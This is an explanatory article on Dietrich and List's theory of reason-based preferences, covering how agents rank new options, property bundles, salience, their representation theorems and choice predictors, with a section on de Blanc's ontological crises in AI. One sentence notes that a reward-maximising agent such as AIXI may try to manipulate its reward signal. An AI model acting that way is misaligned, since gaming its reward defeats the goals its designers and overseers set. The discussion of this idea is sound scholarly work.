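# Reason-based preferences and the ranking of new options

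## Why a new option has no place in an existing ranking

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning a person or anything else that acts to reach goals, should choose or does choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Most of the theory takes the preferences as a starting point. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2012), the economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List try to explain them. They hold that an agent prefers one thing to another because of certain properties of the two things. They call such preferences reason-based, since the properties are the agent's reasons.

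A diner who has ranked every dish on a menu has not ranked the dish that the restaurant adds tomorrow. But if the new dish is cheap and meatless, and the diner already has settled views about price and meat, those views may help the diner rank it. Such views might apply only to new options that closely resemble old ones, or they might guide an agent whose whole picture of the world has changed.

### Orders and utility functions

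Take a shopper choosing among an apple, a banana and a coconut, the three fruits with which Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, illustrate the classical theory. The fruits are the options, the things that the agent ranks or chooses between. Call the set of them $X$. The shopper takes the apple whenever there is one, and takes the banana when the only alternative is the coconut. One ranking accounts for all of these choices:

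$$\text{apple} \succ \text{banana} \succ \text{coconut}$$

The ranking is based on weak preference, where $x \succeq y$ means that the agent likes $x$ at least as much as $y$. If $x \succeq y$ holds and $y \succeq x$ does not, the agent strictly prefers $x$, written $x \succ y$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. A preference order on $X$ is a weak preference relation that is complete (for any two options in $X$, the agent likes at least one of them at least as much as the other) and transitive (if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq z$, then $x \succeq z$). The classical theory adds that in each situation the agent picks an option to which she prefers no other available one. This claim can turn out false, since no preference order would fit if the shopper took only the apple from the full basket but only the banana when offered just an apple and a banana.

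A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options, so that $u(x) \geq u(y)$ exactly when $x \succeq y$. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent the ranking of the three fruits, and so can 100, 2 and 1. The sizes of the gaps matter only when outcomes are uncertain and the agent has to weigh each outcome's utility by its probability.

Now the shop stocks figs, which the shopper has never come across. A fig could go in any of seven places in her ranking: above the apple, below the coconut, in either of the two gaps between neighbours, or level with any of the three existing fruits. (With $n$ strictly ranked options there are $2n + 1$ such places.) All seven enlarged rankings are complete, transitive and consistent with every choice she has ever made, so neither her past choices nor the axioms determine where the fig goes. The utility function doesn't determine it either, because it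 has no value for the fig, which is different from a value of zero that would put the fig below the coconut. A bag that holds either an apple or a fig, with even chances, therefore has no expected utility.

Completeness does not determine where the fig ranks. It requires only that every pair in $X$ be ranked, and once the fig joins $X$, any of the seven places satisfies that requirement.

A more serious reply is that $X$ should have contained figs from the beginning. Dietrich and List themselves assume, in both their 2012 paper and *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), that the options jointly exhaust the relevant possibilities. On this reading, the shopper had a preference about figs all along, and nobody had yet seen her act on it. This is harmless as a modelling convention, but it assumes a lot as a description of a mind, because the shopper then has preferences about every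 fruit she has never heard of. In the 2012 paper, Dietrich and List object to a related strategy, which treats every change of preference as a response to new information about very finely described outcomes. The agent would need to have given each relevant outcome some probability in advance, so she could never have been unaware of one, and she would need beliefs and preferences over an implausibly large stock of possibilities. The same objection seems to apply here. Even if the shopper did have a hidden ranking of figs, the shopkeeper would still not know it.

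### The predictive problem

Dietrich and List call the shopkeeper's difficulty the predictive problem. Suppose an observer works out an agent's preference relation from her past choices. The observer can use this relation to predict a later choice only if it ranks the options in that choice. It ranks only options the agent has met before, unless the observer can extend it to others, and Dietrich and List write that this is difficult when the options are genuinely new.

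The point has been credited to the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's 2009 book on decision theory. Buchak's review of the same year, also titled *Decision Theory and Rationality*, says that decision makers use the theory to guide their own actions, while theorists use it to assess, predict and explain decisions. The fig causes trouble for all of these uses. The shopper can get no advice about the figs from her ranking, and a critic could not accuse her of violating it whether she took one or left it.

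Dietrich and List describe two limited kinds of prediction that remain possible. An observer can predict that the agent will choose as before when the same situation recurs, though a record of her past choices supports this prediction as well as a preference relation does. The observer can also predict her choice from a new selection of old options. Someone who has seen the shopper take apples over bananas and bananas over coconuts, but never seen her offered just an apple and a coconut, can infer from transitivity that she will take the apple. The classical theory offers little beyond this, although Dietrich and List grant that consumer theorists sometimes extrapolate further. They compare the situation with astronomy, where past observations of a comet yield predictions about positions in which nobody has seen it yet.

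They argue that a new option has no place in an existing ranking because the classical theory treats options as primitives, with no inner structure. They say the theory fails to explain preferences for the same reason. If a teacher is asked why she chose teaching over banking, "because I preferred it" explains little. A better answer is that she saw teaching as a way of contributing to society and promoting learning, saw banking as a way of making money and supporting the economic status quo, and ranked the first combination higher. This answer is also more useful for prediction. Someone who knows it can make a fair guess at how she would respond to a job offer from a museum's education department, whereas her bare preference for teaching over banking implies nothing about that job.

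### Ranking properties instead

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes in *Dietrich and List on reasons* that a person who prefers coffee to peppermint tea usually has a reason, perhaps the taste or the caffeine. The preference between the drinks comes from a preference about their properties. The proposal is therefore that the agent ranks property bundles, which are sets of properties that an option can have together, and that the ranking of the options follows from the ranking of the bundles.

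Suppose the shopper cares about exactly two things, whether she can eat a fruit without tools and whether it will keep for a fortnight. The apple has both properties, the banana only the first, the coconut only the second. Her old ranking of fruits then reflects a ranking of bundles:

$$\{\text{no tools, keeps}\} > \{\text{no tools}\} > \{\text{keeps}\}$$

A fig needs no tools and spoils within days. The banana has the same properties, so the fig ranks level with it, which leaves one of the seven possible places. This result depends heavily on the shopper caring about exactly these two properties. If the shopper also minds seeds, they may rank the fig and the banana differently, and an observer who had not noticed this would be fully confident in a wrong prediction.

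The idea goes back at least to 1963, when the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished preferences that rest on reasons from preferences that do not. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976, a reprint of a 1966 paper), Lancaster took consumers' preferences to concern the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. The philosopher Philip Pettit discussed in 1991 how preferences depend on the properties of options. Schwarz points out that analysts who advise on practical decisions already work this way, under the name of multi-attribute utility theory, and he regards Dietrich and List's proposal as a rebranded version of it. On his reading, they add that the properties that count can vary from one situation to the next, which their formal model makes precise.

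A ranking of bundles can run into the same problem, because it too ranks a fixed set of things. The papayas next to the figs need a knife and do not keep, and the shopper has never handled a fruit with neither of her two properties. If she has ranked only the three bundles above, the papaya's bundle could go in any of seven places, just as the fig could before.

If an option either has or lacks each of $k$ properties, there are at most $2^k$ bundles of properties. The shopper cares about two properties, so she has only four bundles to rank, although an unlimited number of fruits could fall under them. Once she has ranked all four, she has ranked every fruit that will ever come into the shop, provided that those two properties remain the only ones she cares about and she can still tell which fruits have them.

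### When the world model changes

Whether she can still tell depends on her world model, the set of objects, states and properties an agent uses to describe the world, predict what its actions will bring about and judge the results. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the standard discussion of what happens to goals when this model, which it calls an "ontology", changes. De Blanc had in mind programmers who give an artificial agent a utility function over the states of a world model that they understand. An agent that can never revise its model will not be very powerful. But if the agent replaces the model, its "original goal may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology". This is an ontological crisis, and the agent cannot make plans to achieve its goals until it resolves the crisis.

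De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the desirability of any state does too. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no clear boundaries. The new model might not include them at all. The agent's utility function takes states of the old model as inputs, but the agent now has states of a different kind.

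An ontological crisis raises the same problem as the fig on a larger scale, because every state of the new model lacks a utility. In the fig example, only the fig lacked one, and the three old fruits kept their places in the ranking.

A milder case in the same paper has an agent in a corridor of four squares, with utility 1 for standing on the square at the right end and 0 for standing anywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc finds it most plausible that the agent should still go to the right end, but allows, with some stretching, that it might stop one square short. The old goal square was both at the right end and fourth from the left, and each answer preserves one of these properties. The square's utility of 1 does not determine which property mattered. The paper then develops a method for translating a utility function from an old model to a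 new one, which selects the right end in this case.

An agent that cares only about its own sensory inputs does not face such a crisis, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learning agent, is of this type because it maximises the values that arrive in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change something in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change, one the agent may try to manipulate. Humans rely only partly on such rewards, and de Blanc holds that they face ontological crises too.

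### Four kinds of novelty

An agent can therefore encounter something new in several ways, some of which are harder to handle with a ranking of properties than others.

- A new option has a familiar property bundle: the fig, which the shopper can eat by hand and which spoils quickly, like a banana.
- Familiar properties form a new bundle: the papaya, which needs a knife and also spoils quickly, as no fruit she had met before did.
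- The agent conceives of a property for the first time: the shopper hears that some fruit travels by air, which had never crossed her mind, and finds that she cares.
- The new world model no longer recognises a property: a shopper who used to pick fruit for its cooling effect on the four bodily humours comes to accept modern physiology, which contains no humours.

The shopper needs no new concepts for figs and papayas, because she already has words for everything she cares about in them and only has to look. Thinking of air freight for the first time is a case of awareness growth, which means conceiving of possibilities or properties one had not thought of, as opposed to learning which known possibility is actual. Dietrich and List suggest that an agent must be able to conceptualise a property before it can motivate her. People who do not distinguish an even number of grains of sand from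 an odd one cannot base a choice on the difference. Once the shopper has the idea of air freight, it may change old rankings as well as new ones, since two apples that used to be equally good may have been transported differently.

The humours example needs no new fruit. The apples and bananas are the ones she has always bought, but she has lost her reason for ranking them. A property's application conditions are what an option must be like to have that property. A property is dissolved if an agent's preferences responded to it and, in the new world model, either nothing meets its application conditions or it is indeterminate what does. Cooling the humours is a property of the first kind. The movement of atoms, in de Blanc's example, is closer to the second, because a quantum physicist would hardly deny that atoms exist but could not always say where one ends.

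One change of world model can also involve several kinds of novelty. A shopper who adopts a physiology that includes vitamins instead of humours gives up on cooling fruit, and may at the same time have to decide how much she cares about vitamin C.

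## How preferences are built from properties

The shopper in the fig example cared about the same two properties throughout, but most people's concerns shift more than hers. Someone who avoids sugar at lunch may not care about it at a birthday party that afternoon, and may rank the same desserts differently there. Dietrich and List model such cases in *Where do preferences come from?* by letting the properties that matter to an agent change over time while her ranking of property bundles stays the same.

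### Options, properties and motivational states

The options in $X$ can be cakes, policies or entire possible worlds, as long as no two can come about together. A property divides $X$ into the options that have it and the options that lack it. Some features, such as a wine's sweetness, come in degrees. To handle these, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) replaces properties with dimensions on which each option has a location.

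A property can be defined extensionally, as a set of options, so that redness is the set of red things in $X$. It can also be defined intensionally, as a description, such as "being red", that picks out a set of options but is distinct from that set. In some elections, the candidates aged fifty or over may be exactly those with at least 25 years of political experience. These are two properties under the intensional definition but only one under the extensional definition, even though a voter could respond to the experience and ignore the age. Dietrich and List use the intensional definition, partly because experiments on framing have found that people's attitudes to an option can depend on its description. Their theorems hold under either definition.

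The choice between a list and a description matters more once new options arrive. Suppose the shopper's list of fruits she can eat without tools contains the apple and the banana. To decide whether to add the fig, she needs the description "can be eaten without tools", which she can apply once she has tried to open one.

At any time, an agent forms preferences based only on the properties that are salient to them. The set of these properties, $M$, is the agent's motivational state. For example, a person who chooses food for its rich taste may, after a bout of gallstones, choose it for its healthiness and no longer care about richness.

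The model takes as given which properties are salient and when. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List sketch three possible accounts of salience but commit to none. On the simplest, a property becomes salient once the agent can distinguish the options that have it from those that lack it. The second also requires her to understand what the property is like. For example, a policy maker may know which foreign policies lead to war but be unmoved because she has no real sense of what a war involves. On the third, a property is salient when the agent attends to it or uses it as a criterion.

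If having the concept is enough for salience, air freight becomes salient to the shopper as soon as she first hears of it. If salience requires vivid understanding or attention, she could know about air freight for years before it affected what she bought.

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains every motivational state that is psychologically possible for the agent. Some combinations of properties may be missing from it. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's 1970 comparison of unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, which suggested that people who focus on the money can lose sight of the good a donation does. If money always crowded out charity for an agent, none of the agent's motivational states would contain both.

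### From bundles to preferences

Let $M_x$ be the set of salient properties that option $x$ has when the agent is in state $M$. This is the option's salient bundle, and it is all that the agent responds to in $x$ at that moment. The weighing relation, written $\geq$, ranks such bundles. Dietrich and List call an agent's preferences property-based if there is one weighing relation such that, for every possible state $M$ and any two options $x$ and $y$,

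$$x \succeq_M y \iff M_x \geq M_y$$

The relation $\succeq_M$ represents the agent's preferences in state $M$. She likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ in that state exactly when the weighing relation ranks the salient bundle of $x$ at least as high as that of $y$. The same weighing relation must apply in every state. If it could differ between states, the formula would require little more than indifference between options with the same salient bundle.

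Dietrich and List illustrate the formula with four cakes. One is sweet and healthy, one is healthy but not sweet, one is sweet but unhealthy, and one is neither. Only two properties can become salient, sweetness ($S$) and healthiness ($H$), and any combination of them can be salient at once. There are therefore four motivational states, and in each of them the cakes have the following salient bundles:

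| Motivational state | Sweet and healthy | Healthy only | Sweet only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{S, H\}$ | $\{S, H\}$ | $\{H\}$ | $\{S\}$ | $\emptyset$ |
| $\{S\}$ | $\{S\}$ | $\emptyset$ | $\{S\}$ | $\emptyset$ |
| $\{H\}$ | $\{H\}$ | $\{H\}$ | $\emptyset$ | $\emptyset$ |
| $\emptyset$ | $\emptyset$ | $\emptyset$ | $\emptyset$ | $\emptyset$ |

Suppose the agent's weighing relation is

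$$\{S, H\} > \{H\} > \{S\} > \emptyset$$

When both properties are salient, each cake has a different bundle, and the agent ranks them in the order of the columns: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, then neither. When only one property is salient, the two cakes that have it tie at the top and the other two tie at the bottom. When neither property is salient, the agent is indifferent between all four.

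One ranking of bundles thus produces four different rankings of cakes, and some of them conflict. For example, the agent prefers the cake that is only healthy to the cake that is only sweet when both properties are salient, but she prefers the sweet one when only sweetness is salient.

This theory is restrictive. Four cakes admit 75 preference orders, counting ties. If the agent's order in each of the four states were independent of her order in the others, there would be $75^4$ possible agents, more than 31 million. With property-based preferences there are only 75, one for each order of the four bundles.

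### Changing preferences without new information

In a 2016 interview with the philosopher Catherine Herfeld, *In Favor of Mentalism in Economics*, List describes a reversal much like the one with the cakes. He imagines that he normally avoids fatty and sugary food, but then enters a restaurant that smells strongly of frying. Flavour replaces health in his motivational state, and he orders the chips. He may not notice the change. His weighing relation and his knowledge of how chips affect people remain the same.

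In orthodox theory, a person's preference between two dishes changes because they have learned something about the dishes. In the 2011 paper, Dietrich and List argue that this is often a poor explanation. A casual wine drinker may know for years that wines differ in acidity before starting to care about it. A businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity is a less clear case, because he may well have learned something from the crash. Their better evidence is that properties can also stop being salient. A poor person who grows rich may stop caring about the features of a policy that affect the poor, while still remembering everything they knew about poverty.

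The 2012 paper adds the case of a man fighting an alcohol addiction. He stays out of a bar because he predicts that wine's tempting properties would become salient inside and reverse his preference against drinking. If his preferences could change only through learning, he would have no reason to protect his present preference from his future one.

The same paper applies the model to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players rank bundles by adding up the payoffs in them. If a player finds only her own payoff salient, defecting is better for her whatever the other does, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0. If the other player's payoff also becomes salient, she still ranks bundles the same way, but her sums now include both payoffs.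 Cooperating then gives 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the other defects, so she cooperates.

Dietrich and List present the weighing relation as the stable feature of an agent, but *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, published in *Noûs*, leaves open whether deliberation can alter it. Many debates in moral philosophy are about how much weight considerations deserve, and people sometimes seem to change their minds in these debates.

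### Two axioms

An observer cannot see a weighing relation. But if the observer knows what the agent prefers in each state, two axioms provide a test of whether any weighing relation fits. The first is that the agent is indifferent between options with the same salient properties:

$$\text{if } M_x = M_y, \text{ then } x \sim_M y$$

where $\sim_M$ stands for indifference in state $M$. If only sweetness is salient, the two sweet cakes must tie. On two of the three accounts of salience, this is true almost by definition, since an agent who does not distinguish two options, or who attends to no difference between them, has no basis for preferring either. It is a real psychological hypothesis on the account that requires vivid understanding, because it then rules out that differences an agent grasps only abstractly could still sway her.

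The second axiom concerns what happens when more properties become salient. If neither of two options has any of the added properties, the agent's preference between the two does not change. For any two possible states with $M \subset M'$,

$$\text{if neither } x \text{ nor } y \text{ has any property in } M' \setminus M, \text{ then } x \succeq_M y \iff x \succeq_{M'} y$$

where $M' \setminus M$ is the set of added properties. If healthiness becomes salient alongside sweetness, the agent's preference between the two unhealthy cakes must stay as it was. The axiom places no restriction on her preference between the two healthy ones. A stronger axiom would cover those too and would make the weighing relation separable, so that properties shared by two bundles never affect how the two rank, but Dietrich and List do not want to assume this in general.

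The *Noûs* paper considers an apparent counterexample to the second axiom. A man prefers dinner at McDonald's to dinner at an organic vegan restaurant run by teetotallers. Then it becomes salient to him whether a dinner includes Bordeaux. This puts him in a more refined frame of mind, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that this description is incomplete, because the sophistication of the food must also have become salient, and only the vegan restaurant's food is sophisticated.

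This may well be right about the diner, but the same reply could defend the axiom against almost any counterexample. The 2011 paper distinguishes two readings of a closely related pair of axioms, and the distinction helps here. On the first reading, the axioms are empirical claims about people. Salience then needs some psychological content of its own, and a defender of the axiom should have independent evidence that the diner began to care about sophistication. On the second, the axioms are rules for identifying the salient properties. The reply is then legitimate, but the diner's change of mind could never have counted against the axiom.

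### Why one weighing relation is enough

Theorem 1, the central result of the 2012 paper, assumes that whenever $M$ and $M'$ are possible motivational states, their intersection $M \cap M'$ (the set of properties salient in both) is also possible. Under this assumption, an agent's preferences satisfy the two axioms if and only if they are property-based.

Property-based preferences satisfy the axioms because options with equal bundles must tie, and adding properties to a state doesn't change the bundle of an option that lacks them. To prove the converse, Dietrich and List construct a weighing relation from the preferences. They rank bundle $A$ at least as high as bundle $B$ whenever, in some state, the agent weakly prefers an option whose salient bundle is $A$ to one whose salient bundle is $B$. The construction would fail if the agent ranked options with the same pair of bundles in opposite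 ways in two states. To rule this out, the proof considers options $x$ and $y$ with salient bundles $A$ and $B$ in state $M$, and two other options, $x'$ and $y'$, with the same two bundles in state $M'$. It then compares both states with their intersection.

1. Every property in $A$ is salient in $M$, because $x$ has the bundle $A$ there, and salient in $M'$, because $x'$ has it there. The same goes for $B$. So these properties all remain salient in $M \cap M'$, where $x$ and $x'$ still have the bundle $A$ and $y$ and $y'$ still have the bundle $B$.
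2. The properties that drop out between $M$ and $M \cap M'$ are ones that neither $x$ nor $y$ has. By the second axiom, the agent's preference between $x$ and $y$ is the same in both states. For the same reason, her preference between $x'$ and $y'$ is the same in $M'$ and $M \cap M'$.
3. In $M \cap M'$, the first axiom makes her indifferent between $x$ and $x'$, and between $y$ and $y'$. By transitivity, she weakly prefers $x$ to $y$ there exactly when she weakly prefers $x'$ to $y'$.

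The verdicts from $M$ and $M'$ therefore agree, because each agrees with the verdict from the intersection.

The argument fails without the intersection. Dietrich and List show this with an abstract counterexample, which can be illustrated with pastries. Three properties can be salient: sweetness, healthiness and cheapness. A fruit cake is sweet and healthy but expensive, a doughnut is sweet and cheap but unhealthy, and a cheese tart has none of the three properties. The agent has three possible states. When sweetness and healthiness are salient, she prefers the doughnut to the fruit cake and the tart, and is indifferent between those two. When sweetness and cheapness are salient, she is indifferent between the doughnut and the tart, and prefers both to the fruit cake. When all three properties are salient, she is indifferent between all three pastries.

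These preferences satisfy both axioms, but no single weighing relation can represent them. In the state without cheapness, the doughnut's salient bundle is $\{\text{sweet}\}$ and the tart's is empty, and she prefers the doughnut. In the state without healthiness, the fruit cake's salient bundle is $\{\text{sweet}\}$ and the tart's is again empty, but she prefers the tart. The relation would have to rank $\{\text{sweet}\}$ both above and below the empty bundle. The conflict arises because sweetness is never salient by itself. If there were a state where only sweetness was salient, the axioms would require her to be indifferent there between the doughnut and the fruit cake, while preferring the doughnut to the tart and the tart to the fruit cake, which is impossible.

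The condition is mild for an agent who can attend to any set of properties. It also allows a good deal of crowding out. But it excludes an agent who can attend to sweetness together with health or with price, but never without at least one of them.

### Which pairs of bundles the preferences rank

The theorem guarantees that at least one weighing relation exists. There may be several, because the agent's preferences determine the ranking of two bundles only if, in some possible state, one option has the first as its salient bundle and another has the second. In the cake example, all four bundles appear together when both properties are salient, so the weighing relation is unique.

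Suppose instead that the agent can care about sweetness or about health but never about both at once. The possible states are then $\{S\}$, $\{H\}$ and $\emptyset$, and these satisfy the intersection condition. Her preferences show that she ranks both $\{S\}$ and $\{H\}$ above the empty bundle. They don't show how she ranks $\{S\}$ against $\{H\}$, since no state contains both properties. Two weighing relations that differ only in how they rank $\{S\}$ against $\{H\}$ therefore generate the same preferences.

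Dietrich and List remark in a footnote to the *Noûs* paper that such undetermined pairs do not really matter for the agent's rational choices. That is correct only until the set of options or the set of possible states grows. If a conversation with a doctor lets this agent consider sweetness and health together, she has to choose between a cake that is only sweet and one that is only healthy, and her earlier preferences imply nothing about which she will take. The shopper's papaya caused the same problem by adding an option instead of a state.

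The weighing relation can run in a circle even though the agent's preferences never do. The *Noûs* paper gives an example with three cars, each with exactly two of three properties: fast ($F$), big ($B$) and environmentally friendly ($E$). A Monster Hummer is fast and big, a Sports Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and a Family Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. When only speed and size are salient, the agent prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid, so she ranks $\{F\}$ above $\{B\}$. When only size and environment are salient, she prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, so $\{B\}$ is above $\{E\}$. When only speed and environment are salient, she prefers the Hybrid to the Hummer, so $\{E\}$ is above $\{F\}$. In each state, her ranking of the three cars is complete and transitive. The circle doesn't make her preferences cyclic because, when all three properties are salient, each car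 has two of them, and she happens to be indifferent between the three pairs.

Dietrich and List then add three new options: a Ferrari that is only fast, an old diesel van that is only big, and an Eco-Prius that is only environmentally friendly. If all three properties are salient and the agent keeps her weighing relation, she will prefer the Ferrari to the van, the van to the Prius, and the Prius to the Ferrari. These preferences form a cycle, so she will no longer have a preference order. New options made up entirely of familiar properties can therefore reveal an incoherence that did not show in her preferences among the old options.

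A second theorem in the *Noûs* paper excludes such circles if every possible bundle is exactly the set of potentially salient properties that some option has. The same condition lets Dietrich and List extend the model to uncertainty. They assume that in each state the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, and adapt the second axiom so that it covers added properties that have no chance of being realised. There is then a function $W$ that assigns a number to each bundle, and the utility of an option in state $M$ is the number assigned to its salient bundle:

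$$u_M(x) = W(M_x)$$

The shopper's bag, which is equally likely to hold an apple or a fig, now has an expected utility. The fig has the same bundle of salient properties as the banana, so it has the same utility, and the bag's expected utility is the average of the apple's and the banana's utilities.

### Dispositions and judgments

If the weighing relation is the stable part of an agent, one would like to know what it is. Dietrich and List offer two main interpretations. The thinner one treats it as a disposition. To rank the bundle $\{H\}$ above $\{S\}$ is to be disposed to prefer an option whose salient bundle is $\{H\}$ to one whose salient bundle is $\{S\}$. The richer interpretation treats the ranking as a set of judgments that some bundles are better than others. These judgments might answer to facts that are the same for everyone or to facts about the agent in particular. On neither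 interpretation must the agent have conscious access to the whole ranking. (Dietrich and List also suggest that one could think of the bundles as a second set of options, the options as the agent perceives them, and of the weighing relation as an ordinary preference relation over these.)

In the interview with Herfeld, List insists that the mental states a successful theory of choice attributes to people are real, and he compares them to the forces of physics. Just as gravity can explain why two bodies attract each other only if it is more than the fact that they do, a preference for apples can explain a choice only if it is more than a tendency to choose apples. A critic could use this argument against the dispositional interpretation, since a disposition to prefer certain options may seem too slight to explain the preferences themselves, but the disposition has more content than any one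 of those preferences. A disposition concerning bundles covers every cake with those bundles, in every state in which the bundles are salient, including cakes that nobody has baked yet.

Not every agent fits both interpretations. List accepts the philosopher John Broome's view that betterness must be transitive, so the car buyer's circular ranking can only be a set of dispositions, not betterness judgments.

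The interpretations also seem to differ over bundles that the agent has never had to compare. Dietrich and List define the disposition for cases where all the properties in both bundles are salient. If the agent cannot attend to sweetness and health at once, no such case arises for a choice between them, and it is unclear whether she has any disposition about it. But she might still judge that health is the better property for a cake to have, just as people can judge something important even when it does not move them at the time. If she does make such betterness judgments, she is more likely to be able to extend her weighing relation to new comparisons.

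### Motivating reasons and good reasons

The *Noûs* paper presents the salient properties as the agent's motivating reasons, the considerations that can affect her preferences. If someone goes to a café because she craves coffee, one of her motivating reasons is that the café has coffee. A normative reason is a consideration that bears on what the agent ought to prefer, whether or not it moves her. A reckless driver has a normative reason to slow down, namely that his driving endangers people, even if he does not care about this.

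A policy maker who thinks only about cheap oil may prefer invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy. The prospect of cheap oil explains this preference but doesn't justify it, since Dietrich and List can hardly think of a mainstream theory of just war that would permit an invasion on such grounds. If the policy maker also considers the war, the preference may reverse.

The same formula can describe the preferences an agent ought to have if one replaces the salient properties with those that ought to count, and the agent's own weighing relation with one that meets the standards of the correct moral or prudential theory. The formula doesn't determine which properties ought to count or how to weigh them. But it does separate the mistake of considering the wrong properties from the mistake of weighing properties badly, and a person can make either one without the other.

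Moral theories can also differ in just one of these respects. On one theory, we should improve the position of whoever is worst off; on another, odd theory, we should improve the position of whoever is best off. Both rank a better position for that person above a worse one. Dietrich and List point out that the two theories can share a weighing relation and differ only in whose position counts.

An agent's salient properties may not include everything we would ordinarily call her reasons. Schwarz gives the example of someone who carries an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is surely a reason to carry it. But if the options are complete outcomes, the choice is between being dry with a slightly tired arm and being wet with both hands free, and it is raining in both. The person cares about staying dry, and the rain matters only because it makes the umbrella a means to that end.

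Schwarz concludes that Dietrich and List model only the reasons that belong to an agent's values, and that a separate theory is needed for reasons that indicate whether an action will serve those values, such as rain as a reason to carry an umbrella. Discoveries about the world affect the two kinds of reason differently. If someone learns that their umbrella leaks badly, the rain is no longer much of a reason to carry it, but they want to stay dry just as much as before.

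## Predicting choices among options never met before

To predict what someone will choose tomorrow, an observer has to know how she weighs properties and which ones will be salient to her then. The model so far takes salience as given. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List make the motivational state depend on the situation of choice, which lets them say exactly which new choices an observer can predict from old ones and when the predictions will be right.

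### Properties that depend on the situation

A context is a situation in which an agent chooses from a set of options, called the menu. It can also have other features, such as a default option, the temperature of the room or whether the agent is drunk. Two supermarkets that stock the same goods are different contexts if one plays classical music and the other plays pop.

Contexts matter because some things people care about depend on more than the option itself. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who is too polite to take the largest slice of cake. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, which applies the 2016 framework to moral theories, explain why no ranking of slices fits this rule. If the plate holds a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take either the medium or the small one, so the medium slice must rank at least as high as the small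 one. But if someone else has taken the big slice, only the small one is polite, so the same ranking must place the medium slice below the small one.

The medium slice has the same size and ingredients on both plates. Only its relation to the rest of the plate has changed. Dietrich and List therefore define a property as something that holds or fails to hold of a pair $(x, K)$, where $x$ is an option and $K$ is a context. Some properties depend on only one member of the pair:

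- An option property depends only on the option. Being fat-free is an option property of a yoghurt.
- A context property depends only on the context. Examples are that the day is hot, or that there is a Rolls-Royce among the cars on offer.
- A relational property depends on both. Examples are being the most expensive car on the market and not being the largest slice on the plate.

Counting the medium slice next to a big one and the medium slice next to a small one as two different options might save the classical theory, but Dietrich and List show that if every option occurs in only one context, any behaviour fits some preference relation. This approach would not help with prediction either, because the agent would never have ranked any of the options on a new menu.

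### Reasons structures

In the 2016 model, an observer explains an agent's choices by attributing a reasons structure to her. The structure consists of a salience function $M$, which assigns to each context $K$ the set $M(K)$ of properties salient for her there, and a weighing relation $\geq$, which is the same in every context.

The observer starts with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of properties that might matter to the agent. Let $\mathcal{P}(x, K)$ be the bundle of all the properties in $\mathcal{P}$ that option $x$ has in context $K$. The salient bundle of $x$ in $K$ keeps only the salient ones:

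$$x_K = \mathcal{P}(x, K) \cap M(K)$$

She chooses an option whose salient bundle ranks at least as high as every other salient bundle on the menu. If several options meet this condition, any of them will do:

$$C(K) = \{x \in K : x_K \geq y_K \text{ for all } y \in K\}$$

(Here "$x \in K$" means that $x$ is on the menu in context $K$.)

The only constraint on the salience function is that if two contexts have the same context properties, the same properties must be salient in both. Otherwise, an observer could explain away any surprising choice by saying that the agent cared about something else that day. The constraint requires the observer to point to some difference between the situations, such as the music or the presence of luxury goods.

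Dietrich and List prove that an agent's choices fit a reasons structure if and only if they meet two conditions. First, when two options on a menu have exactly the same properties in $\mathcal{P}$, she must be willing to choose both or neither. Second, suppose bundle A is available and, for each bundle B on the menu, there is some context in which she chose A while B was available. Then she must be willing to choose A from this menu too. Both conditions depend on $\mathcal{P}$, so choices that fail them when $\mathcal{P}$ covers only colour may meet them when it covers price.

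Dietrich and List illustrate this with guests who choose from a fruit basket at a dinner party. $\mathcal{P}$ contains five properties. Three are option properties, one for each size of fruit (big, medium and small). "Chocolate-offering" is a context property, which a context has when the basket contains at least one chocolate-covered fruit. "Polite" is a relational property, which a fruit has when it is not the last of its kind in the basket.

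A guest called Bonnie always takes the largest fruit. Only the three sizes are salient for her, in every context, and she ranks them in the obvious way:

$$\{\text{big}\} > \{\text{medium}\} > \{\text{small}\}$$

William tries to be polite. He would rather take a small fruit politely than a big one rudely, and his weighing relation is

$$\{\text{big, polite}\} > \{\text{medium, polite}\} > \{\text{small, polite}\} > \{\text{big}\} > \{\text{medium}\} > \{\text{small}\}$$

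However, the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners, so only size is salient to him when the basket contains chocolate. Otherwise, size and politeness are both salient. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple, since its salient bundle is {small, polite} and the banana's is {big}. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, he takes the banana, although his weighing relation hasn't changed.

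### Three predictors

Suppose an observer has seen an agent choose in some contexts and has found a reasons structure that explains those choices. The agent then faces a context the observer has not seen, perhaps with new options. To predict the choice, the observer must work out what will be salient there and which salient bundle will rank highest. Dietrich and List define three rules for this, which they call predictors. Each keeps the weighing relation fixed and applies to more contexts than the one before.

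**Cautious prediction.** The cautious predictor applies if the new context $K$ offers exactly the same property bundles as some observed context $K_o$, where the bundles include every property in $\mathcal{P}$, salient or not:

$$\{\mathcal{P}(x, K) : x \in K\} = \{\mathcal{P}(x, K_o) : x \in K_o\}$$

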